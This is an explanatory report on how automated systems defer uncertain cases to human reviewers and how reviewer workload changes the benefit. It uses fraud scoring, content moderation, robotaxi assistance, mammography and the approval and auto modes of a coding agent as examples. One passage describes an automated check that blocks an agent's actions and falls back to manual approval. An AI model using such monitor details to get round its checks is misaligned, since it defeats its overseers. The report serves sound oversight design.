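# Human review of cases that automated systems defer: who does it, and how workload changes the benefit

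## What deferral is and who receives the deferred cases

Deferral means that an automated system decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person to decide. Online shops use it to detect payments with stolen cards, and social media companies use it to moderate posts. Robotaxi operators keep staff on call for cars that encounter a confusing street, and researchers have studied deferral for reading mammograms. In this report, "reviewer" means anyone who receives a deferred case, such as a radiologist, moderator, remote agent or analyst.

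In machine learning, deferral is studied as "learning to defer". *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, who trained a predictor together with a rule for when to hand over a case. Abstention is closely related but need not involve a person. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a ranking system often falls back on a default ranking when it abstains. Deferral sends the case to a person, so its value depends on that person's time and judgement.

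### From a score to a decision

For example, Stripe processes card payments for online businesses, and its fraud tool, Radar, uses hundreds of risk factors to give each payment a score from 0 to 99. On the default settings in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, Radar blocks payments that score 75 or more and allows those that score below 65. It also allows payments that score from 65 to 74, which it labels "elevated" risk, but on plans that include a review queue, it adds them to the queue for someone at the business to examine.

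The two cut-offs are deferral thresholds, the levels of confidence or risk at which the system stops deciding and defers. These numbers will go out of date. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, the company is replacing the block rule tied to this score with separate models whose thresholds follow the merchant's tolerance for fraud. The three-way division is likely to last longer, since Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* describes the same general practice, in which transactions with low scores pass, those with high scores fail, and people review the rest.

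Murić and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe the general form of the rule, which sets two thresholds on the probability that a case is "positive" (a fraud, say, or a tumour). The system answers no for cases below the lower threshold and yes for cases above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. Some systems use only one threshold. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes software that clears the mammograms most likely to be free of cancer and sends all the others to a radiologist.

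The deferral rate is the share of all cases that the system defers, and coverage is the share it decides itself. Moving the two thresholds apart raises the deferral rate, but the rate also depends heavily on how the scores are distributed, as Murić and Minton point out. A classifier whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 defers few cases. If more ambiguous cases arrive, as could happen with a wave of unfamiliar fraud, the queue grows even when the thresholds stay the same.

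A threshold also defers only cases whose scores show doubt. A fraudulent payment that scores 20 goes through without review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in EU institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists among "flawed assumptions" the belief that systems will hand over control in atypical situations. Many systems cannot reliably assess their own limits, and some have no way to hand over control.

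### Arrangements that resemble deferral

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop intervenes on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Deferral is closest to "on the loop", except that the system picks out the exceptions. A safety driver in a self-driving car, by contrast, has to notice them unaided. People who watch for rare events tend to detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

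Deferral differs from machine advice on every case, though the two are easily confused. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, gave its officers a tool that rated suspects as a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on every suspect, so the tool did not reduce the number of cases they had to decide. The EDPS reports that in practice they frequently followed the rating. The danger in such arrangements is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. When this bias is strong, the machine effectively decides most cases, even though a person formally decides them all.

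The line between advice and deferral can be hard to see even in careful research. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) examines German software that tags some mammograms as normal, an approach it calls "decision referral". In the clinics, radiologists still read the tagged mammograms, so the software was giving advice. Deferral occurred only in a calculation the team added, in which the tagged mammograms skipped human reading.

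The opposite extreme from full automation is to have a person approve every action. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. The deferral rate under such a rule is close to 100%, and nearly all the actions the user reviews are harmless because nothing has filtered them first. People miss targets more often when targets are rare among the cases they see, which is called the prevalence effect, so the user is more likely to miss a harmful action.

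An audit examines decisions after they have taken effect. An auditor can find a pattern of errors and have the system changed, which a reviewer working case by case may never do, but the people in the audited sample have already borne the consequences. Stripe's queue resembles an audit because the payment has normally gone through before anyone opens the case. It is still deferral because the reviewer can reverse the payment, often before the goods ship.

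### Who the reviewers are

The deferred cases waiting for review at any moment form the backlog. The fallback is what happens to a case while it waits, or if nobody reviews it in time. Designers choose the fallback, and it varies more between settings than the reviewing does.

**Screening radiologists.** In Germany, two radiologists independently read four images per woman, two views of each breast. If either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference. Norway also uses two readers. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) reports a median reading time of 25 seconds and a mean of 41 seconds for 438,484 Norwegian readings, excluding any longer than ten minutes. Consensus discussions averaged a little over two minutes and involved two or three radiologists. These times come from ordinary screening, where radiologists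 read every mammogram; deferred mammograms would probably take longer to read. No automatic answer is safe for an unread mammogram, so it has to wait for a radiologist, and a backlog delays diagnosis for the women who have cancer.

**Remote agents for robotaxis.** Waymo, the largest operator for which figures are at hand, had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars, according to its post *Advice, not control* (2026). This ratio is possible because the agents answer requests and do not watch the traffic. In letters published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo describes requests that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, including transmission. Zoox, a competitor, gives its agents the car's view of its surroundings,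 the sound around it, and its planned next move.

Robotaxis only partly fit the definition of deferral. Waymo's car keeps driving while it waits, usually resolves the question before the agent replies, and may reject the advice. If the connection fails, it looks for a safe place to pull over, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. How often the cars need help is unknown outside the companies. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the senator's office, complains that all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose it. The report also disputes that the cars can be relied on to reject bad advice.

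**Content moderators.** According to the EDPS, moderators have only seconds to judge each post, image or video that software has flagged as potentially harmful. Many work for subcontractors. The material includes graphic violence and child abuse, and moderators are often offered no counselling. While a flagged post awaits review, the platform must either leave it up, which lets any harm continue, or hide it, which also silences people who broke no rule until a moderator reaches their post.

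**Fraud analysts.** The reviewer of a card payment sees the main risk factors behind the score and other payments from the same customer, card or internet address. According to Stripe's *Review payments*, the reviewer can approve the payment, refund it, or refund it and report it as fraud. There are few figures for how long a review takes. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on instant payments, assumes a median of six minutes per case but notes that it had "no public source" for the figure. If nobody reviews a payment on Stripe, it usually stands, and if the customer disputes it before the review is finished, the review closes. A merchant can instead authorise the payment and take the money later, but the time limit for this varies with the card and payment method, according to Stripe's *Review uncaptured payments*.

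**Developers who supervise a software agent.** Here the reviewer is the customer. A developer using Claude Code with manual approval sees a prompt with the command the agent wants to run. Since August 2026, new sessions on several plans have started in auto mode instead. In this mode, an automated check allows or blocks each action, and a blocked agent looks for a safer route or asks the user (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval. If nobody is there to ask, the process terminates (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Anthropic puts the volume at "dozens or hundreds" of decisions a day but doesn't give the time per prompt.

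### Five limits on review

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted job seekers into three categories of support, and advisers had the formal power to change the result. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, that the system's presentation made its results hard to assess, and that some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

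Time is the most obvious limit on human review, and the amount a reviewer needs depends on the question. In an EDPS example, a reviewer can confirm at a glance that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is committing an offence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes that an action should go to a review queue only if the time available for the decision is longer than a competent reviewer needs.

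Capacity is the number of cases the available reviewers can decide properly in a given period, and it depends on the number of staff and the time each case takes. Workload is the number of cases each reviewer faces in that period and the effort each case takes. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the limit as an inequality in which the number of cases multiplied by the time each needs must not exceed the reviewers' hours. If it does, some cases go unreviewed, or reviewers examine each one less thoroughly. Less thorough review is harder to spot from outside because the queue still empties. The paper cites patent offices, where examiners who had fewer hours per application after a promotion searched less, granted more patents, and granted weaker ones.

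An operator whose reviewers are overloaded can also send them fewer cases. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. Zoox told Senator Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary. A hospital cannot reduce the number of women due for screening this way.

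Either the human reviewer or the model may have better information. A reviewer can sometimes obtain facts the model lacks, and *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a doctor asking a patient about her medical history. But an analyst who sees only the score and the data behind it has little to add. Stripe therefore advises merchants to attach their own records to a payment, including a street view of the delivery address.

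Reviewers can lose the skill to do a task without the machine once the machine does most of the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore recommends regular unaided practice and planted errors to measure what reviewers catch. Waymo certifies its agents separately for each type of request and retrains them every six months.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree with the system. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff had the power to stop a wrong notice, but targets rewarded them for the number they processed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* states that reviewers with throughput targets should not face career penalties for overruling the machine. How strictly an organisation must meet all five requirements depends on the stakes, and the EDPS (2026) accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk processing.

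### Why the reviewer's average is the wrong number

The benefit of deferral is the harm the system would have caused by deciding the cases itself, minus the harm from reviewers' errors and from waiting. Murić and Minton assume a perfect reviewer, so in their analysis a review can never make a decision worse. Real reviewers make mistakes, and if they are wrong more often than the system would have been on the deferred cases, and the errors are equally harmful, deferral causes net harm.

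A reviewer's accuracy on the deferred cases matters here, and their overall record may not show it, because that record usually comes from a full mix of work, most of it easy. Deferral removes the easy cases, so a fraud analyst who is right 95% of the time on ordinary payments may do far worse on the ones Radar could not classify. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this general problem in 1983, writing that automation leaves people the tasks that designers could not automate. The German reading times are consistent with this. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, 30 on those the software left unclassified, and 99 on those where an alert made them look again, though the last figure includes the time spent on the second look.

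Cases that are hard for the machine are not always hard for a person, however. A car's software may be unable to tell whether a back seat is clean, while an agent can tell at a glance. *PixSim* also makes some cases easier for people than others, by assuming that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, where the device leaves traces, but only 55% of frauds in which the victim was talked into paying. These figures illustrate why a single accuracy figure for "the analyst" would be misleading, since the benefit of review depends on the type of fraud that reaches the queue.

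A reviewer's error rate also changes with working conditions. It can rise if the reviewer sees the machine's answer first (automation bias), if nearly every case in the queue is harmless (the prevalence effect), or as a shift wears on (the vigilance decrement). The burden of waiting varies too. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats the penalty for deferring one more case as dependent on the state of the queue at that moment.

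Any claim that deferral helps also needs a baseline. Comparing the system with the machine alone shows whether the reviewers add anything, and comparing it with people who review every case shows whether automation has lost anything. The same system can be better than one baseline and worse than the other. For example, Anthropic calls its automated check a substantial improvement for developers who had switched off all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who read every prompt carefully.

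For someone already running such a system, comparing it with the same system at a different threshold is more useful than comparing it with the machine alone or people alone. Deferral can outperform both and still send reviewers too many cases, because the benefit from deferring the first hundred can outweigh the harm from deferring the last ten.

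## Models with an accurate reviewer and limited capacity

In the simplest models of deferral, reviewers are usually right and their accuracy does not depend on how many cases they receive. Real reviewers tire, and other models include this effect. The simple models are still enough to work out where to set a threshold and to see why deferring more cases than reviewers can handle leads to more errors.

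### The deferral rule

Suppose a system must either decide a case or defer it. If it decides, the expected cost is the probability that it is wrong times the cost of the error. If it defers, the expected cost is the probability that the reviewer is wrong times the cost of the error, plus the cost of the review. The system should defer whenever deciding would cost more, which means when

r × c > e × c + h

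where r is the system's probability of error on this case, e is the reviewer's, c is the cost of an error and h is the cost of a review. Dividing by c gives a threshold: defer when r is greater than e + h/c. If an error costs $100, a review costs $2 and the reviewer errs on 4% of cases, the system should defer any case on which its own chance of error is above 6%.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that choosing whichever option has the lower expected cost for each case, deferring it or letting the system decide, minimizes the total expected cost. This follows because the total is a sum over cases. The proof requires accurate probability estimates. It also requires that deferring one case doesn't change the cost of any other, which stops being true once cases have to queue for a reviewer.

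The two kinds of error often have different costs. Yu and colleagues study a classifier that predicts whether, on a given day, the Columbia River is warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They assume, for illustration, that missing a warm day costs 100 times as much as a review and that a false alarm costs three times as much as a review. With a perfect reviewer, the system should defer a prediction of "safe" if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, but a prediction of "too warm" only if that chance is above 33%. With one confidence threshold for both predictions, the system would either send reviewers far too many warnings or miss too many warm days.

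The rule is much older than the term "learning to defer". In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed classifiers that can decline to classify, or "reject", a case for a fixed penalty. Chow's rule is to reject when the probability of error exceeds that penalty, and it does not depend on who handles the rejected case or how well. Madras and colleagues criticised this omission in 2018, and their method minimises a total that includes the human's errors. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, by Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, gives a general form of the rule, which reduces to Chow's when every deferral carries the same penalty.

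Such a system is hard to train to minimise errors directly, because the error count changes in jumps and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag solved this in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more answer the classifier can give. During training, the classifier gets credit for the correct answer, and also for "defer" on cases that the human got right. With enough data, minimising their smooth substitute for the error count leads to the optimal rule, which was not true of the earlier version by Madras and colleagues.

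Narasimhan and colleagues found that if each review also carries a fixed cost, training with this method gives some credit to wrong answers, and the classifier's accuracy falls as the fixed cost rises. One of their remedies is to estimate the system's and the human's chances of error first, then compare them. An operator can then change the review cost without retraining, which is useful if reviewers are busier on some days than others.

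More elaborate methods are not always worth the added complexity. On the river data, with a perfect simulated reviewer, Chow's rule had a loss equivalent to 0.416 reviews a day. A model that combined six signals of uncertainty had a loss of 0.567, only slightly below the 0.596 for full automation with a well-chosen cut-off. The six-signal model ranked days by risk slightly better, but it had to identify days with more than a 1% chance of error after training on only 1,195 days. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 13 different classifiers, the six-signal model beat Chow's rule on six of them.

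### An example with four risk bands

A hypothetical system handles 10,000 cases a day and sorts them into four bands by risk. It errs on 0.5% of the 8,000 safest cases, 5% of the next 1,000, 15% of the next 600 and 35% of the riskiest 400. A reviewer errs on 4% of cases in every band, and all errors are equally serious.

| Bands the system defers | Reviews a day | System's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
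|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 320 | 0 | 320 |
| 35% | 400 | 180 | 16 | 196 |
| 35% and 15% | 1,000 | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| 35%, 15% and 5% | 2,000 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| All | 10,000 | 0 | 400 | 400 |

Errors are lowest when the system defers the three riskiest bands, which contain 20% of cases. Deferring everything is worse than deferring nothing, because on the 8,000 safest cases the reviewer makes eight times as many errors as the system.

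Most of the benefit comes from the first 400 reviews, which cover the riskiest band and prevent 124 errors, or about three reviews per error prevented. The second band takes about nine reviews per error prevented, and the third takes 100. If a review costs more than a hundredth as much as an error, the operator should defer only the first two bands and accept the ten extra errors.

If the reviewer errs on 10% of cases instead of 4%, deferring three bands gives 240 errors, still well below the 320 without review. Deferring only two bands gives 190, because the system errs on just 5% of cases in the third band, half the reviewer's rate.

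Human review improves on full automation only if the reviewer is more accurate than the system on the deferred cases. For the river classifier of Yu and colleagues, the reviewer had to be right more than 93.05% of the time. In simulations, overall accuracy was 92.7% without review, 91.3% with a reviewer who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time.

### When reviewers can take only some of the cases

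Suppose the reviewers in the four-band example can handle only 1,000 cases a day. If the system defers the two riskiest bands, they can review every deferred case, and there are 130 errors in total. If it keeps the looser threshold and defers 2,000 cases, half of them get no review. If the reviewers see a random half and the system's answer stands for the rest, the system makes 40 errors on the safest band and 140 on the unreviewed cases, and the reviewers make 40, for a total of 220. The looser threshold was better with unlimited reviewers, but here it leads to 90 more errors for the same amount of review work.

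The extra errors occur because reviewers spend half their time on the 5% band while riskier cases go unreviewed. Taking cases in order of arrival has the same effect as choosing at random, as long as risky cases are no more likely to arrive early. If reviewers took the riskiest cases first, they would get through exactly the top two bands, and total errors would return to 130. The outcome also depends on the fallback for cases reviewers don't reach. In breast screening, unread cases have to wait, so the extra 1,000 would join the backlog every day.

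Yu and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of reviews, the best policy is to rank cases by how much a review is expected to save and defer from the top until the reviews run out or the expected saving falls to zero. Additional reviews therefore bring diminishing returns, because each case is expected to save less than the one ranked above it.

The quality of such a ranking depends on the risk estimates behind it. Yu and colleagues moved their classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on between 34% and 83% of days. A safeguard against unfamiliar data flagged all of the days for review. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, this was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations. When the team fixed the share of days that reviewers had to examine, the safeguard no longer helped, because it gave no indication of which flagged days most needed review.

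Murić and Minton apply a fixed review budget to the two-threshold system described earlier. Reviewing the cases whose probability of being positive is closest to 50% produces the most correct decisions. They also consider the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the system finds). The best range of probabilities to review for F1 need not be centred on 50%.

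One study simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores close to 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. The score distribution suggests that the best achievable F1 without review would be about 0.88. Reviewing 20% of the cases raised it to about 0.93, and further review brought smaller and smaller gains. Precision rose quickly with a little review and then levelled off, while recall improved more gradually, so a service whose main aim is to avoid missing positive cases has reason to review more. A system with less confident scores needed much more review to reach the same F1.

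The curves in these models flatten but never turn down, because the models assume a perfect reviewer. In the four-band example, a perfect reviewer would bring errors to zero if the system deferred everything. But if the reviewer errs 4% of the time, the last 8,000 deferrals add 280 errors. An operator who uses a perfect-reviewer model to choose a deferral rate will tend to set it too high.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) extends capacity limits to a team whose members differ. Its method, DeCCaF, sets how many cases each reviewer takes in each batch, such as a day's work. The limit applies to batches because a team that can handle a month's cases on average may still have too many on a particular day. One model estimates how likely the classifier is to be right on a case, and a second does the same for each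 reviewer. A solver then assigns the whole batch at once, because giving each case to whoever is most likely to get it right could send every case to one outstanding analyst.

The team tested DeCCaF on a public dataset of one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and DeCCaF divided these among a classifier and nine synthetic analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It significantly outperformed the main rival method in five scenarios, but in the sixth it did no better than assigning alerts at random. In one middle scenario, with each missed fraud counted as a cost of 1, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.58 for the classifier alone, 4.0 for random assignment, 3.63 for the rival method and 3.4 for DeCCaF.

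In that scenario, more than a quarter of the analysts' decisions were wrong. Nearly all of these errors were rejections of honest applicants, each weighted about one-seventeenth as heavily as a missed fraud. Reviewers who make many errors can therefore still be useful if most of their errors are the less serious kind.

The experiment is better evidence about which reviewer should get which case than about how many cases to defer. The classifier and the nine analysts each received roughly a tenth of the alerts, so about 90% went to analysts under every method. The analysts were also simulated with formulas, in which their error rates depended on the application and the alert score but not on how many alerts they had already seen.

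Alves and colleagues train DeCCaF's classifier separately from its deferral rule. Training the two together tends to make the classifier weaker on the cases it normally defers, which it has to decide itself when reviewers are absent. They also warn that the method may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and show whether anyone's accuracy has changed.

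### Waiting times near full capacity

A daily limit treats a day's cases as if they all arrived together. In practice they arrive irregularly, and reviewers may have nothing to do in one hour and too much in the next. They can't use the idle hour to review cases that haven't arrived yet, so a backlog forms even when average demand is below capacity.

The simplest queueing model treats the review team as a single server, with random arrivals and random review times. The mean time from a case's arrival to its decision is 1 divided by the difference between the completion rate and the arrival rate. For a team that can complete 60 reviews an hour, the mean is 2 minutes when 30 cases arrive an hour, 10 minutes when 54 arrive and 60 minutes when 59 arrive. At 60 arrivals an hour, the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average.

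A review takes a minute on average however many cases arrive, but each extra case also delays the cases behind it. The total time that cases spend in the system per hour of operation is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each case spends there. Going from 30 to 31 arrivals an hour adds about 4 minutes to this total, going from 54 to 55 adds 2 hours, and going from 58 to 59 adds 30 hours.

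The four-band system should not defer 1,000 cases a day to a team that can complete only 1,000, because the backlog would grow unless arrivals and review times were perfectly regular. The operator needs some spare review capacity, and how much depends on the harm from waiting. A ten-minute delay is serious for a car stopped in traffic but hardly matters for a mammogram.

This formula is not exact for several reviewers working in parallel, though their delays also rise steeply near full capacity. It applies to steady conditions, not to sudden surges such as the one during the San Francisco blackout, when many robotaxis sent requests for help at once.

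### Thresholds that move with the backlog

If deferring a case delays others, the review cost h in the deferral rule includes that delay as well as the reviewer's pay. It therefore rises as the backlog grows, and a threshold set for an empty queue will defer too many cases when the queue is long.

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, built an early model of accurate reviewers with limited capacity. They cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts a month per reviewer. In their model, software provisionally keeps or removes each new post and adds some posts to a review queue. The software has data only on how harmful posts of that type usually are. A reviewer can see how harmful the particular post is and can reverse the decision. A wrong decision does damage until a reviewer corrects it or the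 post's lifetime ends, after which nobody looks at it.

A simple case shows why the two extreme policies, deferring nothing and deferring everything, fail. One post arrives in each period, and reviewers complete one every two periods on average. Since reviewers can handle half the posts, the best achievable loss is about half the loss with no review. A policy that defers nothing suffers the full loss. A policy that defers everything builds an ever longer queue, so posts reach a reviewer later and later, eventually after most people have already seen them. Although the reviewers are always busy, the loss under this policy over a long period is at least two thirds of the loss with no review.

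Lykouris and Weng's rule defers a post only if the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, multiplied by a constant, is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The rule becomes stricter as the queue grows, which caps the queue's length. They prove that its loss relative to a benchmark with the same reviewers grows with the square root of the posts' lifetime, while the loss of the two extreme policies can grow in proportion to the lifetime. A fixed threshold can do as badly as no review, since in the worst case every post falls just short of it.

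Backlogs can also deprive the software of training data, because it learns how harmful posts are from the reviewers' decisions. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, and the software begins with no data on videos. Under a common learning method, reviewers work on the longest queue, which is always the one for text, so they almost certainly never see a video. The software therefore continues to leave all the videos up. To prevent this, Lykouris and Weng reserve one priority place in the queue for a post of a type that the software cannot yet classify with confidence.

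Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, also find that the bar for deferral should rise with the backlog. If an organisation requires a person to review every case above a certain level of risk, however, those cases create a minimum workload that changing the threshold cannot reduce. If that workload exceeds the team's capacity, either the backlog grows without end or some of those cases go unreviewed. In the four-band example, a rule that people must review every case with at least a 5% chance of error would require 2,000 reviews a day. A team that can do only 1,000 could not comply unless the operator hired more reviewers, took on fewer cases or relaxed the rule.

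The same model covers systems that temporarily become less accurate, for example when fraudsters change their methods. Wang and Rachev show that the system should then defer more cases if the increase in risk outweighs the extra congestion. The minimum workload also rises, so a team that is large enough for normal conditions may be too small when its work matters most.

Their simulation is less convincing than their proofs. They state that five reviewers who each complete 1.2 tasks a minute have a combined capacity of 7.5 tasks a minute, but the correct figure is 6. They also report that a moving threshold cut total costs by 55% compared with a fixed one. But the fixed threshold left the five reviewers almost idle, with an average of 0.22 tasks among them, so a better fixed threshold would probably have reduced the difference.

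When the threshold moves with workload, two identical payments can be treated differently because one arrived at a busy time, and more errors get through in busy periods by design. The models allow this because the alternative is to delay riskier cases. An operator might still prefer to pay for spare capacity, especially where people expect equal treatment.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published in October 2026, gives an exact formula for the threshold. The system should defer a case if its probability of being right is below

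1 − M(b)/c

where c is the cost of a machine error, b is the backlog and M(b) is the marginal cost of deferral at that backlog. M(b) consists of the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all future costs from having one more case in the queue. The formula is the basic deferral rule with a perfect reviewer (e = 0) and with M(b) in place of the fixed review cost h. As the backlog grows, M(b) rises and the accuracy threshold falls, so the system keeps cases that it would have deferred with an empty queue. When the queue is full, it defers nothing.

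The paper's experiments assign a penalty of 1 to an error, 0.25 to a review, and 0.03 per round to each waiting case. If experts answered immediately, the system should defer any question on which it had less than a 75% chance of being right. In the main experiments, however, experts complete a review in only 35% of rounds. The threshold for deferring is then at most about 69%, even with no cases waiting, because the deferred question may itself have to wait, and a backlog lowers it further.

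The formula requires the system's accuracy at each confidence level, which can be measured only on the cases it defers. If the first few answers at some level happened to be correct, the system could stop deferring cases at that level, and later errors there would never be found. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a deliberately low estimate of the system's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. As a result, it defers more cases at first, though it still takes the backlog into account.

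The experiments tested small language models from the Qwen family on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). The model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence score. A more aggressive version of the algorithm had the lowest excess cost in all six main comparisons, averaged over 100 runs of 100,000 questions. On the mathematics problems, treating the confidence score as the actual probability of a correct answer worked nearly as well as the standard version. On the medical questions, its excess cost was 20 to 65 times that of the aggressive version. Even when all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time for the larger model and 68% for the smaller one.

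When experts answered immediately, no queue formed, so taking account of it made no difference. When experts were slower, methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse. A threshold that adjusts to the queue therefore helps much more when reviewers are near capacity, and an operator with plenty of spare reviewers loses little by keeping a fixed one.

All of these results assume that experts are always right, and the experiments used the answer key in place of experts. If experts erred on a constant share of cases, the threshold would fall by roughly that many percentage points, for example from 69% to about 65% if they erred on 4% of cases. If their error rate rose with the backlog, the threshold would have to fall faster as cases piled up.

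Reviewers may also apply a moving threshold of their own that nobody programmed. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who receive drafts written by AI and decide which ones need a close check. The level of risk at which they check a draft rises with time pressure and falls as the consequences of a missed error become more serious. A longer queue therefore means that more drafts pass without a close check.

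## Models in which the reviewer's accuracy falls with workload

If reviewers check less closely when they have more to do, an operator can't treat their error rate as a fixed number in the deferral rule. The threshold sets the workload, which affects the error rate, which in turn determines whether the threshold was right.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an alarm prompts an operator to look more closely. They treated the alarm and the operator as two imperfect detectors and showed that the best alarm threshold for the machine alone is not the best for the two together. They concluded that designers could gain a lot by considering the operator's workload when they set the threshold.

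### The four-band example with overloaded reviewers

In the four-band example, reviewers got 4% of cases wrong no matter how many they received, and deferring three bands (2,000 cases a day) gave the fewest errors. Suppose instead that their error rate is 4% up to 1,000 cases a day and higher beyond that.

| Reviewers' error rate at 2,000 cases a day | System's errors | Reviewers' errors | Total errors |
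|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 12% | 40 | 240 | 280 |
| 16% | 40 | 320 | 360 |

Deferring only the two riskiest bands keeps the workload at 1,000 cases and gives 130 errors. Adding the third band raises the workload to 2,000 cases. If the reviewers' error rate then rises to 12%, total errors more than double, and at 16% they exceed the 320 errors made with no review. Adding the third band increases total errors once the reviewers' error rate at 2,000 cases passes 4.5%, and deferring three bands is worse than deferring none once that rate passes 14%.

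At 12%, deferring the third band adds 150 errors. Of these, 70 are in the third band, where reviewers make 120 errors and the system would have made 50. The other 80 are in the two riskiest bands, which reviewers handled well before they took on the third.

The basic deferral rule leaves out those 80 errors. If the reviewers' error rate depends on the number of reviews n, the system should defer a case only when

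r × c > e(n) × c + h + n × e′(n) × c

where e(n) is the error rate at that workload and e′(n) is the amount by which one more case raises it. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from 4% at 1,000 cases to 12% at 2,000. Each extra case then adds 0.008 percentage points to the error rate on about 1,000 other cases, which comes to 0.08 expected errors. Even if reviews cost nothing, the threshold at 1,000 cases is therefore 12% instead of 4%, and the third band, with its 5% risk, falls short.

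An operator who measures the reviewers' error rate and puts it into the basic rule can keep switching between deferring the third band and not deferring it. At 1,000 reviews a day the rate is 4%, so the third band seems worth deferring. Deferring it raises the rate to 12%, which makes it seem no longer worthwhile, so the operator stops and the rate returns to 4%. More gradual adjustments would settle at 1,125 reviews a day, where the reviewers and the system both err on 5% of third-band cases. Total errors would then be 140, ten more than at 1,000 reviews.

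As the deferral rate rises, safety improves and then declines, in an inverted U. This pattern can occur even when reviewers' accuracy is constant. With a constant reviewer error rate of 4%, total errors fell to 120 when the system deferred 20% of cases and rose to 400 when it deferred them all. When accuracy falls with workload, safety peaks at a lower deferral rate (10% here) and then declines more steeply.

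In *Queue & AI*, missed errors can rise sharply even if reviewers are not exhausted, because the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent looking. If a two-minute check misses 4% of errors, a one-minute check misses 20%, so doubling the number of cases in the same hours makes reviewers miss five times the share of errors. The model can also have more than one stable solution for the same workflow, some more congested than others.

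### FALCON

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, present what they believe is the first deferral method to model the effect of workload on a reviewer's accuracy. The method, FALCON, assumes that accuracy w depends on ρ, the number of cases the reviewer has handled so far in the session. During a short warm-up,

w = w₀ + (w_peak − w₀) × (ρ/ρ_peak)²

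and after that

w = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(ρ − ρ_mid)))

The reviewer's accuracy starts at w₀, rises to w_peak after ρ_peak cases, and then falls towards a floor, w_base. The fall is half complete at ρ_mid, and k sets how abrupt it is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 images, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 5 reviews, falls to 85% after about 38, and levels off near 70%.

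FALCON uses each image and the current value of ρ to decide whether to defer that image. Each deferral adds 1 to ρ, which otherwise stays the same. The system learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, each with a randomly drawn fatigue curve, and is rewarded for every correct decision by the classifier or the reviewer. The operator also sets lower and upper limits on the share of images deferred. For a coverage of about 40%, for example, the reviewer has to receive between 55% and 65% of the images. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside these limits.

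The team compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four image datasets. The scores below are roughly the average accuracy, in per cent, over all coverage levels from 0% to 100%.

| Dataset | Task | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Objects and animals, 100 classes | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang | Colon tissue, 4 classes | 84.1 | 83.2 |
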